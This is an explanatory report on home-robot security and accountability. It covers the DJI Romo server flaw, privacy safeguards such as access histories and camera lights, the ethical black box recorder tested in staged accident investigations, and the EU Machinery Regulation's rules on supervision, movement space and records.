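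Buyers can't see whether a maker's server checks permissions, so they tend to rely on certificates. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* lists several from 2025, before the flaw became public, including one for the European consumer security standard ETSI EN 303 645. In 2026, the testing company TÜV SÜD tried to break into a newer Romo and its app and found no problem above low risk. DJI's description of that test doesn't mention the servers, where the February flaw was. In a more relevant test, the tester would log in as one owner and try to reach another owner's robot.

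### When DJI fixed it

DJI says it found the flaw in an internal review in late January and fixed it with two automatic updates, on 8 and 10 February. On 10 February, its spokesperson told The Verge that the company had resolved the issue the week before. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed the reporter thousands of robots still sending him data. DJI then explained that the first update had not reached all its servers. By the next morning, his program could no longer reach any robot, including his own.

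DJI could have discovered the incomplete update by running the same two-account test on every server. Without that test, the company relied on the update process itself to confirm that the update had worked.

Azdoufal doubts that DJI found the flaw by itself. DJI says in a March statement, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, that two independent researchers reported the flaw after its own review had found it. If DJI's account is right, the company knew for at least ten days that strangers could reach its customers' robots.

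Azdoufal also reported that he could view his own camera without the PIN, and described another flaw so serious that The Verge withheld the details. On 17 February, DroneXL (2026) reported that at least one flaw remained unfixed and that DJI had promised a fix within weeks. By March, according to DroneXL, DJI had fixed the PIN flaw, paid a researcher $30,000 for one discovery and promised a wider upgrade within a month. DJI's March statement that its updates "fully resolve the issue" therefore makes sense only if "the issue" means the missing permission check.

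### Why the same data helps owners and strangers

A message from its vacuum every three seconds could have helped the Cambridge hotel find it. At an illustrative speed of 0.3 m/s, the robot would have moved only 0.9 m between messages, so staff could have started searching from a recent position. An absent owner needs to know where the robot is, how much charge it has left and whether it is still working.

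A stranger can learn the layout of the rooms from the same messages. If the owner always starts the vacuum when leaving for work, the messages also show when the home is likely to be empty. The robots' internet addresses revealed each robot's approximate location.

At the Romo's launch, DJI advertised the cameras and microphone as a way to check on the home, talk to family or interact with pets while away. It required two-factor authentication the first time an owner used the camera, encrypted the video and let owners turn the video function off. The first two safeguards don't help if the server sends the data to the wrong person. Turning off video could help if the robot enforces the setting, rather than the app just hiding the picture.

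### Could an owner have noticed?

An owner almost certainly couldn't have noticed someone reading the status messages. The copying took place on DJI's servers, and the robot sent the same messages to the same place no matter how many people received them. Lorenz Keller was testing a Romo at home during those weeks, and he writes in Galaxus' *Unauthorised persons had access to new DJI vacuum robots* that someone may have been watching him test it. He had no way to tell, even though he was watching the robot closely.

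Live video is easier to detect than status messages because the robot uploads much more data. For illustration, a 1-kilobyte status message every three seconds would add up to 1.2 MB an hour, while video at 1 megabit per second would add up to 450 MB. A home router that counts each device's traffic would show the increase, but the owner would have to check it and know that nobody else in the household was using the camera.

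Blocking a robot vacuum's traffic can leave it unusable. TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums* describes an engineer who found that his iLife A11 vacuum was continuously sending logs to its maker. When he blocked the logs, the company remotely disabled the vacuum. He eventually got it working again without the cloud connection.

People who are home notice an intruder who moves the robot or speaks through it. In 2024, for example, hackers used Ecovacs vacuums to chase pets and shout racist abuse. An intruder who only watches through the camera does neither, so the known cases probably underrepresent silent viewing.

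### What record existed

DJI told The Verge that unauthorised viewing of live video had been "extremely rare", so it must have kept some record of access. It said nearly all the activity it found came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". This claim doesn't cover the status messages and floor plans, which Azdoufal's program could collect from thousands of other people's robots. DJI didn't say in that statement or the one in March whether it had contacted the owners in the possible exceptions.

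In March, DJI said it had found no evidence that anyone had misused customer data. How reassuring that is depends on what the servers recorded and how long DJI kept the records, and the company's statements include neither detail. If DJI kept them for 30 days, for example, a search on 10 February would have gone back only to 11 January, though the Romo had been on sale in Europe since October.

The server could also have raised an alarm by itself. In nine minutes, an owner with one robot should receive:

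9 × 60 s / 3 s = 180 messages.

Azdoufal used his token to receive over 100,000 messages from 6,700 devices. A rule that blocks any household account receiving data from more than 20 robots would have stopped him almost immediately. The server could apply this rule without opening the messages, so it wouldn't reduce anyone's privacy. However, the rule would miss a stranger who watched only one home.

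### Controlling who can see the robot

Access control for each device blocks that stranger too. The server checks on every request whether the account has permission for that particular robot. The owner loses no oversight. The maker has to do more work, especially when a family shares a robot or when someone sells one and the previous owner's access has to end.

Permissions can also differ by type of data. A repair technician may need the battery level and error codes but not the video. The maker could receive the heartbeat and raise an alarm if it stops, without receiving a floor plan.

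People who have permission to view a robot's pictures can still misuse them. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review published pictures that test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 had taken in homes, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent the pictures to a contractor to label, and some of the workers had shared them online.

End-to-end encryption offers more protection if only the robot and the owner's phone hold the keys, because the maker's servers then can't read the data they relay. DJI says the Romo 2, launched in September 2026, has end-to-end encryption, but describes it as protecting data in transit and doesn't say who holds the keys. If only the owner held the keys, the maker couldn't view the video to diagnose a fault, and an owner who lost the phone might also lose access.

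### Keeping pictures on the robot

In October 2026, DJI (2026) released Local Data Mode for the Romo 2. The robot needs the internet to make its first map, but once the owner switches the mode on, the app disconnects from the internet and the robot stores and processes its maps and images itself. It can still navigate, avoid obstacles and return to its dock.

techAU's *DJI switches on Local Data Mode for ROMO 2* expects owners to lose remote control while they are away, though DJI hasn't listed the functions that stop working. If alerts stop too, an owner at work won't find out that the vacuum is stuck or has driven out of the front door. The mode would then protect privacy by removing the monitoring. T3's *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums* reports that it is exclusive to the Romo 2 for now, so it doesn't help the owners whose robots Azdoufal reached.

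Storing data on the robot also doesn't protect it if the robot sends out a copy. DroneXL had praised the first Romo for keeping its maps on the device, but The Verge watched one transmit a floor plan.

A better arrangement for an empty home is to process the images on the robot and send only events, such as "stuck in the hall" or "outside the map". A leak would then reveal some of the household's routine but no pictures. But without a picture, the owner can't check whether an alarm is real. If the robot rarely fails, most of its alarms may be false, and the owner would often go home for nothing.

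The robot could send one picture with each alarm. At two alarms a day, a stranger with access would get two pictures instead of continuous video. If a picture is hard to judge, for example because the camera is facing a wall, the owner could ask for a short clip.

### A light that software cannot switch off

Software can turn off an ordinary indicator light while the camera keeps running. To prevent this, a designer can wire the light to the camera's power supply so that the camera can't run unless the light is on. The light needs no network connection, and the owner loses no information.

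But on a vacuum that navigates by camera, the light would be on during every clean, whether or not anyone was watching the video. The light would be more informative at the dock, where the robot doesn't need its camera, but someone would still have to be in the room to see it. The robot could record when the camera had power and show the owner the times later.

A mechanical shutter is a stronger safeguard than a software setting when the owner wants no video at all. Romo 2 owners can turn off the camera and microphone in the app, according to The AU Review's *DJI ups the robot vacuum race with the ROMO 2*, but that relies on software. With a shutter closed, the robot would have to navigate with its laser and bump sensors, and an owner who received an alarm at work couldn't open the shutter to look.

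### An access history for the owner

An access history would show the owner who had received the robot's data. Each entry needs to record the account, the start and end times, and whether the person received status messages, a map, sound or video. The history also needs to cover access by the maker's staff and any invited helper. DJI's list of protections for the Romo 2 includes passcodes, consent, encryption and automatic deletion, but neither an access history nor a camera light.

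The server has to make the entry when it sends the data, because a history of official app sessions alone would have missed Azdoufal, who had written his own program. The server also has to summarise the messages, since a robot that sends one every three seconds sends 2,400 in a two-hour clean. One line recording that an unfamiliar account had received a floor plan and nine minutes of status messages would be enough.

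Most owners would rarely open the history, so the app should alert them when a new account connects. This would cause few false alarms, since households seldom add accounts. However, an intruder using the owner's stolen login would look like the owner unless the history also showed which device had connected.

The Romo's app can delete photos after 14 days, which limits what a later intruder can see. Access records need to be kept longer, because months may pass before anyone discovers a flaw, but the photos can still be deleted on schedule. The maker would still control the server that stores the access records, so an owner who suspects the maker's own staff would need a tamper-evident record, in which any later change is detectable.

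## The ethical black box as a log for robot accidents

An access history shows who received a robot's data. After an accident, investigators also need to know what the robot sensed, decided and did. In Miami and Tallinn, only the companies had the data that could answer the open questions, and nobody has published any data from the Cambridge vacuum.

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Lab, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal data. The word "ethical" expresses their view that deploying a robot without a recorder would be irresponsible, and does not mean that the recorder makes moral judgements.

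Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, imagine an elderly woman who falls and whose assistance robot fails to call for help. Without a recorder, her family would depend on the maker's goodwill to find out why.

### What the record contains

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a free-to-use draft standard, version 0.1, for robots designed to interact with people. The standard specifies the data and its format but no hardware. The recorder keeps one record identifying the robot, its maker and a contact person, and another giving the number and dates of the stored entries. The rest of the memory holds plain-text entries about the robot's operation.

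| Information | How the draft stores it |
|---|---|
| Time | Date and time from the recorder's clock, plus the time on the robot's own clock |
| Position | No dedicated field |
| Sensor readings | Touch, infrared, line-following, rotation, acceleration and temperature; camera stills and sound clips |
| Battery | Charge level |
| Commands received | Text of a typed or spoken command, and the robot's reply |
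| Decision and reason | A four-digit code, with an optional reason in words |
| Actuator state | The position the software demanded from each motor, and the actual position |
| Connection | Whether Wi-Fi is connected, and the signal strength |

The draft's sample entry comes from a small wheeled robot. Two of its eight infrared sensors give higher readings than the rest, the two wheels are at different angles, and the decision field contains code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected". An investigator can see what the robot sensed and how it reacted.

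Storing both the demanded and actual motor positions is particularly useful. If the software sent a command to turn the wheels and they didn't turn, the investigator should look for a broken motor or an obstruction. If it sent no command, the fault is probably in the software. For the Coco robot on the railway, those two fields could have confirmed or contradicted the company's explanation that the hardware had failed.

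However, every field that describes the robot's behaviour is optional, so a maker could follow the draft with entries that contain little more than the time. The robot's version number is also optional, and the draft has no dedicated field for the version of the control software, which an update can change overnight.

The missing position field matters most for a robot that has left its authorised area. The 2020 framework did include the robot's coordinates, taken either from sensors in the home or from wheel movements since the robot left its charger. A maker can add them in a free field. Otherwise, an investigator has to estimate the position by adding up wheel movements from a known starting point. Errors build up in that estimate, and the recorder may already have overwritten the starting point.

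### The staged accidents

Winfield and Jirotka's project, RoboTIPS, tested the recorder by staging accidents with volunteers and asking other people to investigate the accidents. Carl Macrae, an authority on accident investigation in aviation and healthcare, led the investigations in all three main exercises, according to Winfield's *New paper* (2024). He had also co-written the 2020 framework.

In the first scenario, a neighbour finds Rose on her kitchen floor while her assistance robot wanders about, having called nobody. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes a pilot of this scenario in April 2022, with Pepper, a wheeled humanoid, as the robot. Five male colleagues played the owner (renamed Ross), the neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the housing manager. Only the man playing Ross knew the whole scenario. Two Oxford researchers inspected the robot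 and the kitchen, read the log and interviewed all five.

They correctly worked out the robot's role, but Winfield withheld the details because the team planned to reuse the scenario. In July 2022, investigators with expertise in accidents and robot safety also got it right, according to RoboTIPS (2025). Neither account distinguishes between what the investigators learned from the log and what witnesses told them.

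The 2020 framework describes a fictional investigation of the same scenario in more detail. The robot's log covers 24 hours and shows that the robot repeatedly lost its connection to the home's central hub, including around the time of the fall. Its sensors were also producing bad data, and the log has no entry for the fall. The investigators learn from the witnesses that Rose had climbed on a chair, that she wasn't wearing her alarm bracelet, and that the cleaner regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which had probably damaged its sensors.

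They combine this evidence using why-because analysis, checking whether the outcome would still have happened without each suspected cause. They conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. The example explains the method well but can't show that it works, because the same people invented both the evidence and the answer.

The second exercise, in June 2023, involved a girl's attachment to a toy robot dog whose behaviour a software virus had changed. The team staged only the investigation, to avoid upsetting a child. The investigators identified the cause of the dog's misbehaviour from witness accounts and the log.

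### An accident that nobody saw

The third exercise, in February 2024, is the best documented. The project had planned to simulate a driverless-car accident but used an exoskeleton instead, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes two accidents in a mock warehouse. Paul, who is wearing the exoskeleton, quarrels with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike goes home, and Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps working alone. A box then falls on his face, and a second supervisor finds him unconscious.

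Other volunteers played the senior manager, the paramedic and the manufacturer's representative. The recorder was meant to store 12 values a second: six from the muscle sensors and the control decisions based on them, and six giving the position, torque and temperature of the elbows. On the day, a fault prevented it from logging the muscle-sensor data.

The investigators couldn't establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The two men disagreed, and although the log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, the investigators had low confidence because muscle data was missing. The log could also have missed a push, because a half-second shove has an even chance of falling between two readings taken a second apart.

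The investigators were much more confident about the second accident. Paul said that the exoskeleton had stopped responding, whereas the senior manager suspected that Paul was upset and had made a wrong movement. In the log, every value dropped to zero at the time of the accident. The investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power, as the team had disconnected it on purpose. There was no eyewitness and the victim remembered little, but the log supported Paul's account over the manager's plausible alternative.

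Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power failure, but they also recommend adding a heartbeat entry because zeros could equally mean that the recorder had failed. The recommendation is more convincing than the claim, since a fault had already kept other data out of the log that day.

The investigators had trouble interpreting the log and wanted a tool to plot the values or play them back. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* recommends similar software for humanoids, with a time slider and a 3D reconstruction of the robot's posture. The investigators also felt they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions. However, they warned that a log can be misleading because it records only part of what happened.

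These exercises show that a log can help, but not how much. The group that proposed the recorder also wrote the scenarios, and it doesn't report having investigators work on the same case without a log.

### How often to record and how much to keep

The draft suggests storing motor positions and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds, camera stills every 10 seconds, and commands whenever they arrive. In 2 seconds, a vacuum moving at 0.3 m/s travels 0.6 m, so its path would be fairly clear from the log. A delivery robot at 2.2 m/s travels 4.4 m in the same time, enough to go from the kerb into the path of a car, and a humanoid could fall over between two entries.

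Recording more often costs very little if the entries are text. The following example is illustrative. The draft's sample entry is slightly over 200 characters long, so assume 200 bytes, stored once a second:

200 bytes × 86,400 s = 17 MB a day, or 6.3 GB a year.

Video at 2 Mbit/s takes 1,250 times as much space:

2,000,000 bits/s / 8 × 86,400 s = 21.6 GB a day, or 7.9 TB a year.

A small memory card could hold a year of text, but video would fill a 1 TB drive in 46 days. Still images are a compromise, since saving one every 10 seconds takes 2.7 GB a day if each is 307,200 bytes, the size of the draft's example image. The draft writes images as hexadecimal text, which doubles the space they need.

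Raw data from research sensors can take up far more space than a text log. *Boxi* (2025) describes a sensor unit that records about 25 GB in 10 minutes, which would be 3.6 TB a day. For a home robot, it makes more sense to store text continuously and keep detailed data only around unusual events. A buffer holding the last 30 seconds at 100 entries a second needs 600 KB, and the recorder could save it whenever the robot falls, hits something or loses track of its position. These saved buffers would miss failures the robot doesn't detect, so the continuous text log is still necessary.

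When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries. According to the 2020 framework, aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds may be enough for a car crash, which people usually notice at once, but a robot's owner may not discover an accident until the evening or the end of a holiday. If the robot keeps moving after an accident, as Pepper did, the recorder keeps overwriting the evidence.

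The draft's example recorder contains 400 entries. If that were its full capacity, it would keep only the last 13 minutes at one entry every 2 seconds. With 1 GB for the illustrative 200-byte entries, it would keep 58 days, which should be ample for most investigations, though the law may require a longer period. Pictures raise the same privacy problem as the Romo's camera, so it may be better to delete them sooner.

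### Clocks and power cuts

The draft stores the robot's time alongside the recorder's in case the two clocks disagree. Investigators also need to compare the log with records from a door sensor, a router or an operator's server. Suppose a clock gains 20 microseconds every second, an illustrative but ordinary error. After a month without correction, it will be 52 seconds fast, which could make an operator's command sent before a collision appear to come after it. Regularly setting every clock from the same internet time service prevents this, and the log should record each correction.

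One of the draft's examples contains a timing mistake. A "Run" command has the same timestamp as an earlier "Halt" command, 08:40:27.1, although it appears between entries from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. This is presumably a copying error, but an investigator who found it in a real log couldn't be sure of that.

A power cut erases whatever is still in the robot's working memory. If the recorder copies its entries to permanent storage once a minute, it can lose up to the last minute of data, the part investigators most want to see. A small battery or capacitor can give the recorder time to finish writing. In the warehouse exercise, the exoskeleton sent its data by Bluetooth to a laptop with its own power, so the log survived.

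Data in permanent memory can also survive severe damage to the device. *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (2026) reports the recovery of crash data from the memory chip of a car's badly damaged airbag module. A robot run over by a train may be damaged more severely, so a delivery company should keep a copy of the log on its server, though that copy will have gaps whenever the connection fails.

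The draft lets the recorder run as a program on the robot's own computer, where it has the same weakness as a drone's geofence that runs on the autopilot's hardware. A separate unit avoids this weakness. Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, which keeps a faulty recorder from disturbing the robot, but the robot then gets no signal if the recorder stops working. Something else has to check the recorder, or the owner may discover the fault only after an accident.

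### Making changes visible

In the draft, each log entry ends with a checksum, a short code that software computes from the rest of the entry. If a memory fault changes a digit, the code will almost certainly no longer match. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which doesn't protect against deliberate changes because anyone who edits an entry can compute a new code to match.

A stronger design links the entries with a cryptographic hash function, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same result:

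hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If somebody deletes the words "obstacle detected" from an entry, that entry's hash changes, so the hashes of all later entries no longer match. Removing an entry from the middle also breaks the chain.

A maker with full access to the robot could still edit the entry and recompute every later hash within seconds. To make such tampering detectable, the robot can regularly send its latest hash to someone the maker doesn't control, such as the owner or an insurer. They could then detect changes to entries older than the last hash sent, or deletion of the end of the log. Sending a 32-byte hash once a minute uses 46 KB a day and doesn't reveal the log's contents. When the recorder overwrites old entries, it has to keep the hash of the last one it deleted, or nobody can check the oldest entry that remains.

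*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) cites *Black Block Recorder*, a 2019 proposal by White and colleagues that uses a blockchain, a chain of linked records with copies on many computers. For one household vacuum, sending a hash of its log to the owner's phone would be simpler.

A hash cannot show that an entry was true when it was recorded. If the robot's position estimate is wrong, the hash chain preserves the error. In the fictional case, the robot never detected Rose's fall, so even a perfectly secure log would have had no entry for it.

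### What the robot did, and why

For a robot that follows written rules, the reason field can record the rule that triggered an action. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) says that a log of the robot's ethical governor, the part that checks its actions against ethical rules, should let investigators discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. That is realistic if people can read the rules.

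A learned policy computes its output through a very large number of multiplications and additions rather than rules of this kind, and no single step corresponds to a reason. *ROVER* (2025), which tests such policies, defines a system as a black box if its internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about, so that only its inputs and outputs are observable.

In the earlier example, a robot clearing the table throws away the owner's tablets. The log could contain the image of the packet and the movement of the arm towards the bin. The network may have mistaken the packet for rubbish, or it may have recognised that it wasn't rubbish and thrown it away anyway because the instruction was to clear the table. The inputs and outputs would be the same in both cases. A language model could fill in the reason field with a sensible sentence, but that sentence might not describe the calculation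 that moved the arm.

Investigators can learn more by removing the packet from the stored image, running the network again and checking whether the arm still moves to the bin. Why-because analysis applies the same test to events. To do this, they need the exact version of the network, full-quality images and any random numbers it used to choose between plans. One compressed image every 10 seconds would not be enough. If the arm no longer moves to the bin, the test shows that the packet affected the movement, but not how the network processed it.

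### Who reads the log

The fictional robot's log contained useful warnings that no one read until after the accident. The robot had been losing its connection for a day and had asked for help aloud, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem. The investigators therefore recommend that the robot send such faults to a maintenance engineer over a separate mobile connection. If an engineer had received those messages in time, the robot might have been able to raise the alarm when Rose fell.

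Airlines and hospitals routinely investigate near misses as well as accidents, and they usually keep those investigations separate from disciplinary action so that staff speak openly. An owner whose robot nearly falls down the stairs has no comparable investigator to call. Unless the maker collects such cases and changes its design, the same thing can happen in other homes.

### Adoption since 2025

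Robot makers have shown little public sign of adopting the draft. RoboTIPS presented its findings on the staged accidents at a conference in Paris in February 2025 and was a finalist for a UK research award that March. Salvini (2025), a member of the project, considers robots as witnesses to accidents. A spoken account from the robot would be convenient, but the robot could base it on the recorder only by reading its own log, which would break the rule that data flows only from the robot to the recorder.

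*Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), an August preprint that has not been peer reviewed, specifies an independent component that produces evidence of how mobile robots in industrial plants behaved. In June 2026, a platform launched in Beijing began giving each humanoid robot a unique identity that it keeps from manufacture to recycling, according to the Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). An identity can help investigators trace who made and repaired a robot, but they would still need a log to find out what it did on the day of an accident.

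That log may be spread across several companies. 陈, 原 and 李 (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, point out that one company may build the robot, another supply the AI model and a third run that model in the cloud, and the customer may change the permissions. The model company may not know how the robot moved, and the robot's maker may not be able to explain a model update. Investigators can reconstruct an accident only if the companies' records of versions, permissions and events match. A recorder on the robot could help by storing the model's version and an ID number for every request the robot sends to the cloud.

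## The European Machinery Regulation on supervision, movement space and records

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will require the makers of some robots to build in remote supervision, keep the robots within a defined space and store certain records. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Machines that a maker placed on the market under the directive before that date can stay on sale, so a robot in a shop in the summer of 2027 may still follow the old rules.

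The EU has amended the regulation twice without changing its starting date. The 2024 amendment deals with goods needed in a crisis. The second, in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), concerns AI and took effect on 27 July 2026. Many of the position papers sent to the European Commission contained requests to postpone the cybersecurity requirements, but in April the Commission foresaw no delay, according to the draft minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

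The Commission is also preparing a non-binding guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by a machine-safety consultancy, reports that the expert group approved four provisional chapters on 5 November 2026. One covers tampering and parts of the rules on control systems. The editors are still finalising the explanation of autonomous mobile machines, so for now manufacturers must rely on the legal text to interpret the supervision rules.

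### Must anyone be watching?

The technical requirements are in Annex III. Its section 3.2.4 concerns autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines whose essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. "Where relevant", such a machine needs a supervisory function that works as follows:

- The supervisor receives information remotely, enough for a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
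- The information alerts the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention.
- The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position and state.
- The supervisor can give these orders only while able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and while its protective devices work.
- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine cannot operate.

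The last rule requires the supervisory function to stay active whenever the machine runs, but the supervisor may do other things between alerts. Section 3.1.1 defines the function as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts. Under another section, designers must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, a requirement that is hard to reconcile with having someone watch a camera feed for a whole shift.

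So nobody has to watch continuously, but it is less clear whether anybody has to be available. The regulation defines the supervisor as a person responsible for supervising the machine, and alerts sent to an inbox nobody reads would probably not reach that person. However, Annex III covers how makers design and build machines, not how owners staff them. It sets no maximum number of robots per supervisor and no response time. Section 3.2.4 doesn't clearly forbid the 27-minute average wait in the earlier queueing example. Member states may add their own rules to protect people when machines are in use, so a national law could set a time limit.

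The regulation doesn't define "active" either. The simplest meaning is that the software is running and connected to the supervisor's device. The robot could check this with a regular heartbeat signal, but it would keep operating if the supervisor had fallen asleep. A stricter meaning is that a supervisor has logged in, which doesn't prove the person is at the desk. Checking for presence would take something like the button many train drivers must press at intervals, and section 3.2.4 doesn't require one.

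On either meaning, losing the connection should stop the robot, because the supervisor no longer receives anything. The Oxfordshire inspection robots, which kept working through network failures, would need a different design if section 3.2.4 applied to them. Section 3.3.3 explicitly requires remotely controlled machines to stop automatically if they detect no validation signal within a specified time, but section 3.2.4 has no such timing rule. Section 1.2.6 also requires that a lost connection not create a hazard, so a humanoid could not lock its joints and fall over.

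The words "where relevant" give makers some discretion, because the maker's own risk assessment determines which requirements apply. A mower maker could argue that obstacle sensors, a boundary and automatic blade stops make a remote supervisor unnecessary. If the authorities accepted that argument, the mower could legally run with no supervisor connected.

### What the supervisor may order

Read literally, section 3.2.4 forbids a supervisor from stopping the robot remotely when the camera fails, because the supervisor may order a stop only while able to see the machine. That would be absurd in an emergency, and section 1.2.1 requires that nothing impede stopping. A maker can satisfy both sections by having the robot stop automatically when the camera or a protective device fails. The guide could usefully confirm this.

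The list of orders a supervisor can give does not include steering around an obstacle. Someone who does that becomes a "driver", a term that includes people who guide a machine by remote control. Under these rules, the Coco operator in Chicago would have been a supervisor until taking control and a driver when the robot went through the bus shelter. The distinction matters because a supervisor's order must leave the robot's own safety functions working. That requirement wouldn't have prevented the crash, because the robot's sensors had trouble detecting the glass.

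An autonomous machine must also either work in an enclosed zone with protection around its edge or detect people, domestic animals and dangerous obstacles nearby. Some machines need both. A mower in an ordinary garden needs detection because the boundary wire that confines it doesn't stop a child from entering.

Current robots can't fully meet the duty to alert the supervisor to unforeseen situations, because a robot can't report a failure that it doesn't recognise. Where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, Annex III requires the maker only to come as close to it as possible. But if a second, independent position check is cheap and widely available, a maker who relies on one localisation system would have trouble claiming to have done that.

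### The defined movement space

Section 1.2.1 comes closest to requiring a geofence. If a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", its control system must not cause it to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.

The regulation doesn't specify who defines this space. An autonomous machine's instructions must describe its intended travel area, working areas and danger zones, which suggests that the maker defines it. But the maker of a home robot doesn't know the floor plan, so the instructions will probably refer to whatever area the owner maps. If the owner forgets to draw a line across the front door, the defined space could include the landing. In Chandler, the police perimeter would have become a limit only after DoorDash entered it as a boundary.

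The rule prohibits a robot from leaving its movement space but does not require an alarm or a record if it does. An alert is mandatory only if the robot needs a supervisory function and the exit counts as unforeseen or dangerous. The limit on tasks has a similar weakness, because a robot that throws away tablets while clearing a table may still be performing its defined task.

Whether this limit applies depends largely on the term "self-evolving", which the regulation doesn't define. A mower that follows a fixed boundary probably isn't self-evolving and so wouldn't be covered, although its own safety standard restricts how far it may go. A learned policy is harder to classify. On a narrow reading, a network that the maker trains once and that never changes in the customer's home isn't self-evolving, because its behaviour doesn't evolve after the sale. This reading fits the regulation's references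 to an "intended evolution" during the product's life.

On a broader reading, any behaviour that comes from machine learning counts. This fits the regulation's purpose better, because the European Union explains in the introductory recitals that it wants to cover machines that learn new actions and work in unstructured surroundings. Under the narrow reading, the maker of a humanoid could retrain its network on a server, send out a new version every month and argue that no individual robot ever evolves. The wording favours the narrow reading, but that reading would exempt many of the robots that most need a limit. IBF Solutions reports that the guide's editors haven't fully agreed on their text about AI safety functions.

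### Which records, and for how long

Sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 require several kinds of record.

| Information | How long | Who can use it under the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after the sale | Five years after the upload | A national authority, on reasoned request |
| Safety-related decisions by software in self-evolving machines | One year after collection | A national authority, on reasoned request |
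| Evidence of changes to software or its configuration | No period in section 1.1.9 | Not specified |
| Software currently installed that the machine needs to operate safely | Available at all times | Not restricted |

Suppose a maker uploads new safety software to a self-evolving robot on 1 March 2027, and the robot hits someone a month later. The record of the upload must be kept until March 2032, but the data on the robot's decision not to brake may be deleted in April 2028, possibly before a dispute reaches court.

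A year is still long compared with how long the recorders described earlier keep data, but the limits on what must be recorded matter more. The one-year rule covers decisions by software that performs a safety function, such as a program that brakes for people. It doesn't clearly cover the network that directed the robot to pick up the tablets. It also doesn't specifically require records of the robot's position, its camera images or an operator's commands, and it doesn't prescribe a format or a memory that survives a crash. A maker could comply with a log that would not have established what happened on the railway crossing in Miami.

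Section 1.1.9 covers tampering. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard, and the maker must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. An overnight update therefore leaves a trace, which the draft standard for the ethical black box doesn't guarantee.

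This section of the regulation would not have required a record of Sammy Azdoufal's access to other people's DJI vacuums, because he received data without changing any software. Another reason is that the section concerns physical hazards, and a stranger looking through a camera doesn't create one.

### What an owner or injured person could obtain

The regulation gives neither of them a right to the one-year or five-year records. Both sets of records exist "exclusively" to show that the machine conforms to Annex III when an authority asks. An injured person could complain to the market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale. The authority could then request the data, but the regulation doesn't entitle the person to see the reply.

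The scope of "exclusively" is debatable. The word may limit only what this regulation obliges the maker to do, so a court could still order disclosure under another law. A maker might instead argue that it bars anyone from using the data for any other purpose. The first reading seems more likely, since lawmakers who wanted to keep accident evidence from courts would probably have said so plainly.

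Other EU laws may give more access to records. The Data Act entitles users of connected products to much of the data the products generate in use, and the revised Product Liability Directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence if a claim against it is plausible. Neither law helps if the robot didn't record the relevant events.

A machine must provide information, in an easily accessible form, about which safety software is installed. An owner who noted the earlier version can use this to tell whether an update preceded an accident. The maker must also supply instructions, a declaration of conformity and a contact address. A maker that has reason to believe a machine doesn't conform must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must immediately inform the national authorities if there is a risk.

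Authorities may know little about accidents at home. The European Commission uses accident data to decide which types of machine need stricter checks, and it has commissioned a study of that data. The Commission says the study concentrates on accidents at work. The contractor tried to include other accidents from the European Injury Database, but the data structures were incompatible. If this gap in the data continues, a household robot could injure many people before a pattern appeared in the statistics.

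### Which robots the household exclusion covers

Many household robots fall outside the regulation. Article 2(2)(p) excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, insofar as they come under the Low Voltage Directive or the Radio Equipment Directive. The Low Voltage Directive covers electrical equipment between 50 and 1,000 volts AC or 75 and 1,500 volts DC. The Radio Equipment Directive covers products that communicate by radio, and the recitals give the example of a washing machine with Wi-Fi.

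The Machinery Regulation doesn't apply to a home robot vacuum with Wi-Fi, because it is a household appliance that comes under the Radio Equipment Directive. Oddly, a simpler vacuum with no radio may come under the Machinery Regulation, because its battery voltage is usually too low for the Low Voltage Directive.

The domestic exclusion wouldn't cover the Travelodge vacuums because their maker developed them for hotels. Cambridge is outside the EU, but a paper on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website confirms that the EU machinery rules apply in Northern Ireland. A maker that sold such a vacuum to a Belfast hotel after the starting date couldn't rely on the exclusion.

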